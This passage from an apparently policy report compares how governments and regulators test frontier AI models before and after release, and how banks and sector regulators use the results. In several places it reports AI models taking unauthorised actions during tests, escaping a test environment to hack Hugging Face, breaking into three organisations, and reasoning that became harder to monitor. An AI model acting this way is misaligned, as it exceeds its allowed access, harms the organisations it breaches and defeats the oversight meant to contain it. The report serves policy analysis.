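Testers find things that companies want to know. After the July incident at AISI, Anthropic investigated the 9 of 43 runs in which Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions, to learn about the model's alignment, meaning how well its behaviour matches what its developers intend. It published *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) in October, alongside an independent report from AISI. The results embarrassed both organisations, but Anthropic learned of a serious fault it could study and try to correct. Government testers can also bring secret knowledge of real attackers, which no private contractor can sell.

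Tests are good for a company's reputation too. When the Commerce Department restricted Fable, one of Anthropic's first arguments was that the US government and AISI had tested Fable's safeguards. A company that stayed out while its rivals took part would have to explain why. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, warned clients that voluntary arrangements with wide participation tend to become expected standards, and that firms outside them may face informal pressure.

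Government contracts give companies another reason to stay on good terms with officials. Early in 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", which effectively blacklisted it, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). Within about two months the White House was drafting guidance to let agencies get around the label and use Anthropic's new models. On 5 June a directive told agencies to end contracts with AI companies that limit how the government uses their technology. The directive doesn't concern pre-release testing, so it is only indirect evidence about why companies share models. But it shows that the government is willing to use its spending to punish a company that displeases it. Anthropic kept working with testers throughout the dispute, so contracts can't be the whole explanation.

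Companies also want to avoid harsher government action. They had just escaped a mandatory 90-day review when the export controls showed that the government could remove a model from the market within hours. Sharing the next model early is a small burden by comparison. Anthropic has gone beyond voluntary cooperation and asked for a legal process for blocking unsafe releases, with clear rules that apply to every frontier developer. A company that already submits to tests would lose little from such a law, and less than its less cooperative rivals.

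Britain has much less bargaining power than the United States. AISI can offer the companies useful findings and a good reputation, but the British government can't impose American export controls and buys far less from them than the US government does. When the two governments wanted different things in September, the companies had strong reasons to follow the American one.

### Strengths and weaknesses

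Voluntary access is quick to arrange. CAISI began with two short agreements in 2024 and had a long record of evaluations before Congress passed any law on the subject. The agreements are also easy to adapt, which is useful when each generation of models needs new tests. A statute could have locked in the methods of 2024, or failed to pass, as the draft order failed in May.

Cooperation also gets testers things that are hard to compel. Developers give CAISI models with reduced safeguards, and Anthropic has promised to have its own engineers work alongside the government's testers. A company that expected to be fined for what the testers found would be more likely to have its lawyers answer the testers' questions. The joint publication in October is probably the best example of candour, since Anthropic publicly examined its own model's misconduct.

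The same freedom lets companies decide which models count as major, when testers receive them and which governments to include. CAISI has done more than 40 evaluations, but that total doesn't show how many important models it never saw. The gaps may not be random, because a developer has the most to lose from testing when it suspects a problem or is racing a rival to release. AISI can at least make a refusal awkward, as the publicity over Mythos 5.1 did, but only if the refusal becomes known.

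Neither institute can delay a release, even if its testers find a severe danger. The White House did delay GPT-5.6, but it did so through a request backed by other powers rather than through CAISI's agreement, so the delay isn't evidence that the agreements work by themselves.

Politics may be the most serious weakness of voluntary access, because it can undo the benefits of trust. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) criticised Washington's approach as volatile. It argued that restricting foreign access, including for other countries' safety institutes, weakens the evidence governments would need in a shared crisis. The EU, for instance, negotiated for weeks for access to Mythos and lost it within days. A restriction just before release also does not slow the development of more powerful models inside the company.

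A law could require officials to give written reasons, apply the same deadlines to every developer and allow a company to appeal. Anthropic had none of these protections on 12 June, although it had done nearly everything officials could ask of it under a voluntary system. A law would still not remove politics from testing, since a government can abuse a statutory power or decline to use it.

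## What do binding rules require before release?

Binding rules can require frontier developers to assess their own models, give officials a right to test the models, or forbid release until officials grant a licence. Under a duty to assess, the developer does the testing and may have to defend it later. A right to test gives the government its own evidence, but the developer can release the model whatever the result unless a separate legal power prevents it.

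The EU's AI Act mainly requires developers to assess their models. The European Commission can also test a model and demand its withdrawal, but developers don't need the Commission's permission to release one. California, New York and South Korea have lighter assessment requirements. China comes closest to requiring a licence, although its officials mostly check what a chatbot writes rather than whether it could help with a cyberattack.

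### The AI Act from training to release

The AI Act's duties for developers of general-purpose models began on 2 August 2025. Models on the EU market before that date have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to PubAffairs Bruxelles' *EU rules on general-purpose AI models start to apply tomorrow*. The Act's separate rules for high-risk uses begin in December 2027 and August 2028, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

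The developer must first notify the Commission that a model will cross the compute threshold, often before training has finished. This puts the developer in contact with the AI Office early but does not start a waiting period. The other duties apply throughout the model's lifecycle, which the Commission considers to begin with the large pre-training run, according to Arnold & Porter's *Generally Speaking* (2025).

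The developer must then evaluate the model using standardised protocols and tools "reflecting the state of the art", and must conduct and document adversarial testing. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 55 Obligations for Providers of General-Purpose AI Models with Systemic Risk* reproduces the wording. The developer's own staff can do this work. Because the standard follows the state of the art, tests that were good enough in 2024 may not satisfy the law now. For example, the 40 public hacking challenges that CAISI gave Claude that year would reveal little about a model that can take over a simulated company network.

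Next, the developer must assess and reduce systemic risks to the EU, including those that "may stem from the development, the placing on the market, or the use" of the model. The Act defines a systemic risk as one specific to the most advanced capabilities, with a significant effect on the EU market because of the model's reach or its harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society. It does not set a level of risk at which a developer must withhold a model, so two companies could find the same danger and make opposite decisions about release without either clearly breaking the law.

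Article 55 requires developers to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay and to protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattacks. Developers need good security well before release, because a thief who copies the weights can use the model without the developer's safeguards.

### What the Code of Practice adds

Article 55 is short, and most of the practical detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts wrote and the Commission published in July 2025. Signing is voluntary. Signatories can use the Code to show that they comply with the Act, while other developers must do so another way. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

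Under that chapter, a company first writes a framework explaining how it will identify risks, measure them and decide whether they are acceptable. It must consider at least four kinds of risk: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. It should go ahead with a model only if it judges the risks acceptable under its own framework.

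The company then writes a report on each model that gives the evaluation results, describes the safeguards and explains why the company considers the risks acceptable. The AI Office should normally have this report by the time the model goes on the market. A company acting in good faith can deliver it up to 15 business days late if it supplies an interim version, so the public could be using a model for three weeks before the regulator has the full report. By contrast, AISI had finished testing GPT-6.2 Astra before its release.

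The Code also requires independent outside evaluators, with two exceptions. A company does not need them if its model is similar to, and at least as safe as, one that has already been through the process, or if it searched early and found no one qualified. The second exception is realistic because few people can test frontier models, but it gives companies little reason to help train more evaluators.

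The deadlines for a first report on a serious incident are more exact than anything in the Act itself. act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act* explains that companies should report what they know and record what is still missing. The time allowed depends on the harm:

- two days for serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure;
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including the theft of a model's weights;
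- ten days for a death;
- fifteen days for other serious harm, for example to a person's health or to property.

The Code's main weakness is that companies choose the standards by which they judge themselves. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, takes two examples from OpenAI's safety report on GPT-6 Astra. When Astra refused a task in a capability test, OpenAI counted the refusal as a success, assuming the model could have done the task. OpenAI also released Astra even though its reasoning had become harder to monitor. Both decisions may be defensible, but they are judgements about which mistakes and risks to accept, and better testing would not settle them. Martino Lena wants the AI Office to publish a list of such decisions and have every developer explain how it made them. This would make it much easier to notice when one company is more lenient than the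 rest, though it would not set a safety standard.

### The Commission's powers

If the AI Office doubts a developer's account, it can use Article 91 to demand documents and information. After consulting a board of representatives from the member states, it can then evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. Article 92 allows this when the documents are not enough to show whether the developer is complying, or when the European Commission wants to investigate a systemic risk, for example after an alert from its scientific panel. The Commission can request access through an API or other technical means, including source code, but must give its reasons and a deadline.

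*Article 93* lets the European Commission request measures where "necessary and appropriate". The Commission can ask a developer to reduce a risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern. It can also ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and the text does not attach the same condition to this stronger power. If the developer offers commitments during talks with the AI Office, the Commission can make them binding and close the matter.

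Although the Act calls these measures requests, ignoring one can be expensive. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the maximum fine is 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The two figures are equal at a turnover of €500 million:

0.03 × €500 million = €15 million

The Commission can fine a developer for breaking the Act's rules, withholding or falsifying information, refusing access to a model, or ignoring a requested measure. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could face a fine of up to €600 million. The Commission has to find intent or negligence and give the company a hearing, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

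These powers are better suited to correcting a release than preventing one. The wording on restricting a model might cover one about to go on sale, but the Commission would first have to learn of the danger and act before the developer released the model. The Act does not require the developer to wait while the AI Office reads its report or runs a test. Recalling an open-weight model after release would have almost no effect.

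### The first information requests

The AI Office held technical discussions with developers before its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it still prefers to start with these. It may use its formal powers when discussions are not enough, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*.

Mätzler, whose firm represents model developers in the EU, reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the first formal requests for information went out on 24 August. Borak (2026) reported on the requests on 26 August in *AI companies get information requests from EU on safety, transparency measures*, so the 29 August date given in a legal commentary on Mondaq can't be right.

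Nemko Digital's *EU AI Act enforcement starts with AI lab security requests* describes two sets of requests. One went to more than 30 companies that had not published a summary of their training data or joined the informal discussions. The other, on safety and security, went to developers of some of the most advanced models. It asked how they prevent people or other AI systems from stealing a model, what access they give outside evaluators, what they do with the evaluators' recommendations, and how they monitor use after release.

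Mätzler notes that the document was titled "Simple request for information". A company can decline to answer a simple request about some AI systems, but Article 101 allows fines for failing to comply with requests about general-purpose models. The questions are sensible because a company that lets outsiders test its models but ignores their advice gains little safety, and a published framework would not reveal that it had ignored them.

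The AI Office also has more scientific help than it did in the spring. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026) reports that Alessandro Abate, a computer scientist at the University of Oxford, has filled the long-vacant post of lead scientific adviser. A scientific panel of 60 independent experts supports the office, and employees of AI companies can report violations through a new secure channel. But only 40 of the office's 140 staff worked on AI safety, according to Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*, so it will depend heavily on information from developers and outside evaluators.

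### How the EU got access to Mythos

The EU's attempt to get access to Claude Mythos began before its powers took effect and continued afterward. The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI* reported that in spring 2026 OpenAI offered the Commission access to its own cyber model, GPT-5.5 Cyber, while four or five meetings with Anthropic had produced no access to Mythos. When a journalist asked whether the Commission had requested Mythos, its spokesperson avoided the question.

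In late May Anthropic proposed giving access to ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. The two sides spent months arguing over the type and extent of that access, and the US restrictions on foreign users made the talks harder. On 10 September the Commission confirmed that ENISA was testing Mythos 5, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026). By then Anthropic had launched Mythos 5.1, which ENISA did not receive.

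Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's vice-president for technology, had said that access to models would become mandatory in August where necessary. Yet the Commission attributed ENISA's access to "constructive engagement" with Anthropic and did not mention Article 92. It may have had good reasons to hesitate to use that power. The Act applies to models on the EU market, and Anthropic had not offered Mythos to the public. Article 92 also covers evaluations by the AI Office or its appointed experts, and does not entitle every EU agency to a model for finding software flaws.

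A legal power would not have removed the American restrictions either. If the US government forbids a company to share a model that EU law requires it to share, the company has to break one law or stay out of the European market. Staying out is costly because the market is large, which gives the EU more influence than Britain has. But the three-month wait suggests that this influence does little to help officials get a model quickly.

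### Evaluators inside companies

The AI Office is considering a different way to learn about models, by placing outside evaluators inside the companies. The European Commission's *Call for participants* invited experts to a January 2027 workshop on "embedded evaluation", in which independent evaluators would have employee-like access to a company's internal models, systems, staff and documents over an extended period.

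An evaluator who works inside a company for months could examine a model while staff are already using it, review incident records and learn in advance about new training methods. That would address some of the problems of testing in the last two weeks before a release. But evaluators who spend this long in a company may become too sympathetic to it, and a company that pays them can influence them. The workshop will therefore consider rotating evaluators and making them wait before taking a job with a company they have assessed. It will also ask what evaluators may publish and how long a company can delay publication.

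The AI Office has been working on a way to score outside evaluators on their qualifications and independence. Experts from 19 organisations discussed its proposal in July 2026, according to the European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*. Under the proposal, evaluators should be free of the developer's managerial, financial and operational influence. This standard is good but hard to meet because developers pay for much of the work. Martino Lena notes that Hungary has proposed putting the EU's own safety teams inside frontier companies. This would reduce the financial conflict but require staff the AI Office does not yet have.

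### Does the Act cover a model still being tested?

Two accidents in the summer of 2026 made this question urgent. OpenAI's models escaped an isolated cybersecurity test, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic's Claude broke into three organisations during tests that a contractor, Irregular, had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Both companies told the Commission before they told the public, according to *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks* in The Indian Express.

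In October the Commission formally asked both companies how many incidents had happened, whether they had affected European companies, and how the developers had since changed their risk assessments. KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages* reports that the replies arrived on 24 November. On 4 December, Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported, citing people familiar with the matter, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or possibly in January. A spokesperson said only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

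The companies can cite several parts of the Act in their defence. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) sets out the current text. Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and Article 2(6) excludes models developed and used solely for scientific research. The definition of a general-purpose AI model also leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. IAPP's *Top 10 operational impacts of the EU AI Act* concludes from these provisions that the Act regulates only models placed on the EU market.

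But other parts of the law imply that a developer has duties before release. It must notify the Commission during training in some cases, and Article 55 expressly includes risks that stem from development. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) adds that a model can count as being on the market when its developer builds it into its own system. Purely internal uses are exempt if they are not essential to a product or service and do not affect people's rights, but this exemption does not apply to models with systemic risk.

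Internal use is the more promising argument for the Commission. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, cites OpenAI's technical report, according to which an "internal-only research model" had the largest confirmed part in the Hugging Face attack. If OpenAI's staff were already using that model to build products sold in Europe, the company would have more difficulty describing the model as mere research. Pistillo (2025), in *Internal Deployment in the EU AI Act*, identifies four ways to bring internally deployed models within the Act's scope, but acknowledges that the research exclusions complicate the case.

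A Commission official has argued differently, saying that the Commission will not apply the rules during testing but that they apply if a model leaves the test environment and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* reports that this broad interpretation could lead to the first legal battles over the Act.

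This would be a practical compromise, since it leaves ordinary experiments alone, but the text gives it limited support. None of the exclusions ends simply because a test goes wrong. Article 2(8) makes an exception for "testing in real world conditions", but the Act defines this as temporary testing of an AI system for its intended purpose, outside a laboratory, to gather data. An unintended break-in fits that definition poorly. The exclusion also covers only the time before a model goes on the market, so it would be a much weaker defence for a company whose model escaped during a test after release.

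Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) describes the case as the Act's first enforcement test. If the companies won, the Act would require a developer to assess a model's dangers before selling it, but not to contain them during the assessment. Other laws, including those against hacking, would still apply. The Court of Justice would make the final ruling, but probably not for several years.

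### California and New York

California's law is clearer about models that a company uses but has not released. Governor Newsom signed Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. It covers developers that train a model with more than 10^26 operations. Its main duties apply to "large frontier developers", meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates' revenue.

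A large developer must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, secures its model weights and manages internal use. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass harm, committing certain serious crimes without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's control.

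By the time the developer releases a new model, it must publish a report summarising its risk assessment and the extent to which outside evaluators took part, though the law does not require it to use any. For models in internal use, it sends summaries of its catastrophic-risk assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. State officials can therefore learn about a dangerous model that the company never sells. The AI Act may or may not allow regulators to do the same.

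Developers have 15 days to report a critical safety incident, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent danger of death or serious injury. The definition is narrow, covering deaths and injuries after a theft of weights or a loss of control, harm from a catastrophic risk, and some cases in which a model deceives its own developer. A break-in like the one at Hugging Face, in which nobody was hurt, would not necessarily count, although the European Code treats serious cybersecurity breaches as reportable.

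New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The legislature's original version would have banned developers from releasing a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 only after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed that ban and brought the law close to California's. Companies have 72 hours to report an incident, and a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee the companies.

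The penalties are small for companies of this size. California can seek up to $1 million for each violation, and New York can seek up to $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for later ones. Publicity and the risk of a lawsuit probably matter more. The California attorney general can sue a company for not following its own published framework, so promises like those made in Seoul have some legal force.

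California's law requires companies to write down a plan and be honest about it, but a company can still publish a poor plan, follow it faithfully and release a dangerous model. The law also gives companies an incentive to keep their plans vague, because vague promises are easier to keep than precise ones, and many company frameworks were already vague.

### South Korea and China

South Korea's AI Basic Act came into force on 22 January 2026. It requires developers of AI systems above a compute threshold to identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's lifecycle, monitor safety incidents and submit the results to the Ministry of Science and ICT. A decree set the threshold at 10^26 operations and added conditions about advanced technology and the seriousness of the risk, so the requirements are likely to apply to few systems.

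The ministry can investigate a suspected violation and order the company to stop or correct it. The maximum fine for ignoring such an order is 30 million won, or roughly $20,000, and the government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. South Korea therefore has a legal duty much like the EU's, but a large developer would hardly notice the penalty. The duty's main use may be to give Korean officials a legal reason to ask foreign companies for information.

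China's Interim Measures for generative AI services took effect on 15 August 2023. A company that offers the public a service capable of influencing opinion or mobilising people must carry out a security assessment, or hire someone else to do it, and register with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. Officials review the application and test the service before it launches, so registration works much like a licence.

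A 2024 technical standard, which later became the basis for a national standard, lists 31 risks a company should test for, including subversion of state power, discrimination, intellectual property breaches and privacy violations. The company draws at least 1,000 questions from a bank of 2,000 or more, and at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. It also draws at least 300 questions that the model should refuse, and the model must refuse at least 95% of them. To discourage needless refusals, the standard limits refusals to 5% of a sample of questions the model should answer.

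These tests are much more exact than anything in the AI Act, but they check a model's answers rather than its dangerous capabilities. A model that refused political questions and answered the rest politely could pass even if it was extremely good at hacking. The Measures also exempt research and services that are not offered to the public in mainland China, so a company can use a powerful model internally without registering it. The Chinese system shows that a government can make developers wait for approval before a launch. It is weak evidence that a government could make approval depend on tests for dangerous capabilities, because checking a chatbot's answers is far easier than measuring what an agent could do with tools and time.

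The table compares these laws with the voluntary tests in Britain and the United States.

| Place | Who tests | When | Can officials stop a release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | The developer, usually with outside evaluators under the Code; the AI Office can also test | During development and before release, then throughout the model's life | No approval needed; the Commission can demand restriction, withdrawal or recall, backed by fines |
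| California | The developer | Report due by release; regular summaries on internal use | No |
| New York, from January 2027 | The developer | Report due by release | No |
| South Korea | The developer | Throughout the system's life | No approval needed; the ministry can order a violation to stop |
| China | The company or a hired assessor, then officials | Before a public service launches | Yes, by refusing registration |
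| United Kingdom | AISI, by agreement | Before and after release | No |
| United States, federal | CAISI and other agencies, by agreement | Before and after release | Not under the agreements; officials have used export controls and informal requests |

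## How do frontier testers and sector regulators share the work?

Frontier testers examine a model, while sector regulators supervise the firms that use it or that criminals might use it to attack. Each side learns things the other needs to know, and in Britain they exchange this information mainly through committees and informal contact. EU law requires developers to inform the companies that build on their models, and requires the AI Office to help national regulators. In the United States, the Treasury takes part in both frontier testing and sector regulation.

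### British regulators' existing powers

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) plans to make full use of its existing powers over AI under financial services, consumer and money-laundering law before seeking any new ones, its chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, told MPs in October 2026, according to Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026). He did identify a gap in financial regulation, which doesn't cover tools that give general financial information without recommending anything to a particular person. That could include a general chatbot that people ask about their pensions. Rathi thought the boundary might eventually have to move, but that Parliament and society should decide.

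The FCA says it also lets firms test AI under its supervision, through its AI Live Testing scheme and a "sandbox" that Anthropic helps support. In October it published its first examples of good and poor practice. It expects senior managers to be personally responsible for AI systems and will extend its rules on reporting major incidents to cover serious AI failures and near misses.

The Bank of England supervises the safety of banks and insurers through its Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), and its Financial Policy Committee looks for threats to the whole financial system. Parliament's Treasury Committee accused the Bank of a "wait and see" approach to AI. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor, rejected this in *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). She also described work on how AI agents might affect trading. Insurance Journal's *Bank of England Says it Is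 Testing AI Risks to Financial System* (2026) reported that one concern is "herding", in which many traders do the same thing at once.

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency regulates AI that counts as a medical device, and its AI Airlock scheme helps manufacturers work out how to test such products. Ofcom, the communications regulator, enforces the Online Safety Act against illegal content and content harmful to children, including some chatbot output. It also oversees the security of telecoms networks, so AISI's results on cyberattacks are directly relevant to its work.

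Ofcom, the FCA, the Information Commissioner's Office and the competition regulator coordinate through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum. Neither the medicines regulator nor AISI is a member. Finance has its own body, the Cross Market Operational Resilience Group (CMORG), which the Bank of England chairs jointly with the trade association UK Finance. When the Treasury Committee asked who led the financial sector's response to frontier AI, Bailey (2026) replied in *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier* that cyber resilience was a shared responsibility, and named the Treasury as the lead department in a footnote. Shared responsibility is normal in British government, but it could leave a bank under attack unsure who is in charge.

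AISI gives these regulators its published results and its advice. Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, wrote that the Bank could draw on AISI's expertise. AISI also joined a CMORG meeting with firms in May 2026. But AISI has no statutory duty to warn a regulator about a model, and regulators have no statutory right to its unpublished findings.

### What EU developers must pass on

The AI Act requires developers of general-purpose models to give downstream companies enough information to understand a model's capabilities and limits, and to meet their own legal duties. The developer must describe the tasks the model is meant for, its acceptable uses, the inputs it takes, the tools needed to build it into a product, and the type and origin of its training data. Developers of free and open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

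The list doesn't include the results of safety tests. Developers of the most capable models must document their adversarial testing for the AI Office, but a company that builds hospital software on the same model has no automatic right to see these records. Companies that signed the Code of Practice also promise to answer downstream firms' further questions, normally within 14 days, if the firms need the answers to understand the model or obey the law. A large bank might secure more in its contract, but a small software company probably could not.

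The Act's high-risk rules apply to the finished system, in uses such as hiring, credit scoring and policing and in regulated products such as medical devices. The company responsible for the system must manage its risks, check its data, keep records and make human oversight possible. It must also complete a conformity assessment before sale, although for most of the listed uses it can do this itself. Farrell points out that the Act requires no such assessment of a general-purpose model with systemic risk. A tool that sorts job applications therefore needs an assessment even when the far more capable model it is built on doesn't.

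These rules were due to begin in August 2026 for the listed uses and August 2027 for regulated products. The Digital Omnibus amendments postponed these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively. The AI Office can therefore enforce the rules on models for 16 months before the high-risk rules on how a bank uses them begin. Banking, data protection and medical-device laws still apply in the meantime.

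National authorities will enforce most of the high-risk rules. With some exceptions, the AI Office supervises a system when the same company developed both the system and its general-purpose model, as OpenAI did with ChatGPT. It also supervises AI built into the largest online platforms and search engines. If a Spanish bank builds a credit-scoring system on an OpenAI model, the AI Office oversees the model and Spain's financial supervisor oversees the system. A national authority that cannot finish an investigation because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office, which must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days, but British regulators have no comparable arrangement.

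### Why did the US Treasury get a leading role?

American agencies also apply older laws to AI. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised more than 1,000 medical devices that use AI. It can approve a manufacturer's plan for future updates, so that each planned update does not need a new review. This works well when the manufacturer controls the changes, but a manufacturer that builds on a frontier model through an API may not control when the model changes.

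Lenders must give rejected applicants specific reasons, whatever software made the decision. In 2011, the Federal Reserve and another bank supervisor issued guidance telling banks to have people independent of a model's developers check it. They wrote the guidance for ordinary statistical models. A bank can examine the formula it uses to predict defaults much more thoroughly than a frontier model whose weights and training data it never sees.

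Executive Order 14409 told the Treasury to form the clearinghouse for software flaws that became Gold Eagle, and made it one of three agencies in charge of testing and access to covered frontier models. The order names neither the FDA nor the Federal Reserve. The text published by the White House gives no reason for the Treasury's role, but a likely reason is that the Treasury was already the federal department responsible for protecting the financial sector's critical infrastructure. Banks are obvious targets for cyberattacks and have the money and staff to use new defensive tools early. The Treasury also contains the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, and it leads the G7's group of financial cyber experts jointly with the Bank of England.

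This makes sense for banks, but the Treasury knows much less about hospitals and power grids. The order partly addresses this gap by telling the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get defensive tools, including covered frontier models where appropriate. These organisations have the fewest specialists, so access to a model may do little unless someone also helps them use it.

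### How the warning about Mythos reached banks

Claude Mythos Preview, which took over a simulated company network in AISI's tests, was the first serious trial of these arrangements. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April 2026, and within eight days AISI had published its results and the British government had written to business leaders.

The governor of the Bank of England seems to have had no earlier warning than the public. Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes him saying on 14 April that "last Friday, you wake up to find" that Anthropic might have cracked open the world of cyber risk. That Friday was three days after the model's announcement. His remark was casual and his staff may have known more, but it suggests that AISI's access to unreleased models had not given him time to prepare.

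Financial firms waited over five weeks for detailed advice. On 15 May, the Bank of England, the FCA and the Treasury told them how to respond (Regulation Tomorrow, *BoE FCA and HM Treasury publish joint statement on frontier AI models*, 2026). In the version the FCA published, they advised boards to learn about the risk and firms to fix software flaws faster, keep track of outside software, restrict access to their networks, and prepare to recover quickly. They also suggested checking insurance. The statement added no new expectations, so a well-run bank probably lost little by waiting for it. CMORG published guidance in June.

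Banks also wanted the model itself, so they could search their own software for flaws before criminals did. Milliken's *UK banks still lack access to Mythos AI model, BoE's Bailey says* reports that British banks still had no access on 29 May. Bailey said that Anthropic was willing to share the model for a trial, but that this had become "somewhat caught up in the process with the U.S. administration". AISI had tested the model weeks earlier, but its access had not helped the banks get the model. By 14 July firms were trying such models on their own systems, Nathanaël Benjamin, a Bank of England director, told the Treasury Committee (*Oral evidence*, 2026).

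Finding a software flaw is only the first step in fixing it. By 22 May Anthropic had used Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software and had reported 1,596 of them, about 7%, to the people who maintain it. Mozilla repaired 423 bugs in its Firefox browser in one month, around 20 times its normal rate. These figures come from the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report July 2026* (2026), which also explains what a firm has to do after a flaw is found. The firm's staff check that the flaw is real, judge how serious it is, work out which services it affects, and then test and install a repair without interrupting those services, since a rushed repair can itself cause an outage.

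Delaying a patch is also dangerous, because a published patch shows attackers where the flaw was. Frontier models help them turn new patches into working attacks within hours, according to A&O Shearman's *Proposed Financial Services Cyber And AI Guidance* (2026). A bank may have to choose between installing a patch it has not fully tested and leaving a known flaw open while it finishes testing.

The Bank of England used AISI's results to build three scenarios. In the best one, firms find and repair flaws faster than criminals can exploit them. In the second, large banks cope, but a failure at a shared supplier, or in energy or telecoms, disrupts several of them at once. In the worst, criminals get highly capable models quickly and the backlog of known flaws grows sharply. The two tracks worked together here, with AISI measuring what the models could do and the Bank working out what that could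 mean for payments and lending.

Energy and telecoms companies could act on the government's letter and the NCSC's public advice, which was mostly to repair known flaws, control access and prepare to recover. Power companies often have old equipment that they can't easily update or switch off, so they may find it harder than banks to repair flaws quickly. Bailey hoped the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would improve protection in these sectors. In November the NCSC warned that Britain should prepare for an AI-powered attack on its critical infrastructure within two years, according to the Cyprus Mail.

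In July the Bank of England set up a forum where systemically important firms share what they learn about using frontier AI for defence. The Bank's *Frontier AI Information Sharing Forum (FAISF)* (2026) lists the FCA, the Treasury and the NCSC as the other participants, but not AISI. Smaller banks are not in the forum either, although many have fewer specialists and may find it harder to make repairs faster. The general lessons the Bank publishes from the forum help them a little.

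### A bank adopts a frontier model

Suppose a medium-sized British bank wants an assistant for customers who have fallen behind on their loans. It rents a frontier model through an API and connects it to customers' accounts. The assistant can explain charges and agree new repayment plans. AISI tested the model before its release.

| Question | AISI's model test | The bank and its regulators |
|---|---|---|
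| Can the model help someone attack a network? | Yes, a main subject of the test | The bank can only strengthen its own defences |
| Can a customer trick the assistant into revealing someone else's account? | Partly, through general tests of safeguards | The bank must test its own set-up |
| Does it explain charges correctly and treat people in difficulty fairly? | No | The bank must check, and the FCA can act if customers suffer |
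| Can the bank keep serving customers if the model becomes unavailable? | No | The bank needs a fallback, and regulators can examine it |
| Has the developer changed the model since the test? | Only if AISI tests it again | The bank may notice only when answers change |
| Could many banks' assistants make the same mistake at once? | No | One bank cannot find out alone |

The bank cannot rely on a few trial conversations. Suppose it checks 300, chosen at random, and finds no serious mistakes. If the assistant actually made a serious mistake in 1% of conversations, the chance of seeing none would be:

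0.99^300 ≈ 0.05

A perfect trial therefore doesn't quite rule out a 1% error rate. If the assistant has 20,000 conversations a month, that rate would mean 200 serious mistakes a month. The bank needs to keep checking conversations after launch, and a senior manager needs the authority to switch the assistant off.

The bank also has to test all the tools, workflows and controls it has built around the model, which the Bank of England's *Frontier AI* (2026) calls a "harness". The article is about cyber defence, but the point applies equally to customer service. For example, an assistant that can only propose a repayment plan for a member of staff to approve is much less dangerous than one using the same model that can change the plan alone.

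A firm's fallback matters because a model can become unavailable. When Anthropic switched off Fable 5 in June 2026 because of American export controls, a British bank using it would have lost its assistant that day, through no fault of its own or of the model. A second model or a team of trained staff would keep the service going, but both cost money, and the second model might need separate testing.

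Nobody fully covers the last two questions in the table. If the developer updates the model, AISI may not retest it, and the FCA does not supervise the developer. The bank can ask for advance notice and rerun its old tests, but those may miss a new fault. A shared fault is the larger risk, because ten banks that rent the same model could each test it responsibly and still misinform customers in the same way. A Bank of England and FCA survey found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of firms' high-materiality systems, the ones that matter most (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*). Only a body that sees many banks is likely to notice a shared fault, and it would then need AISI's help to trace it to the model.

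### Secret findings

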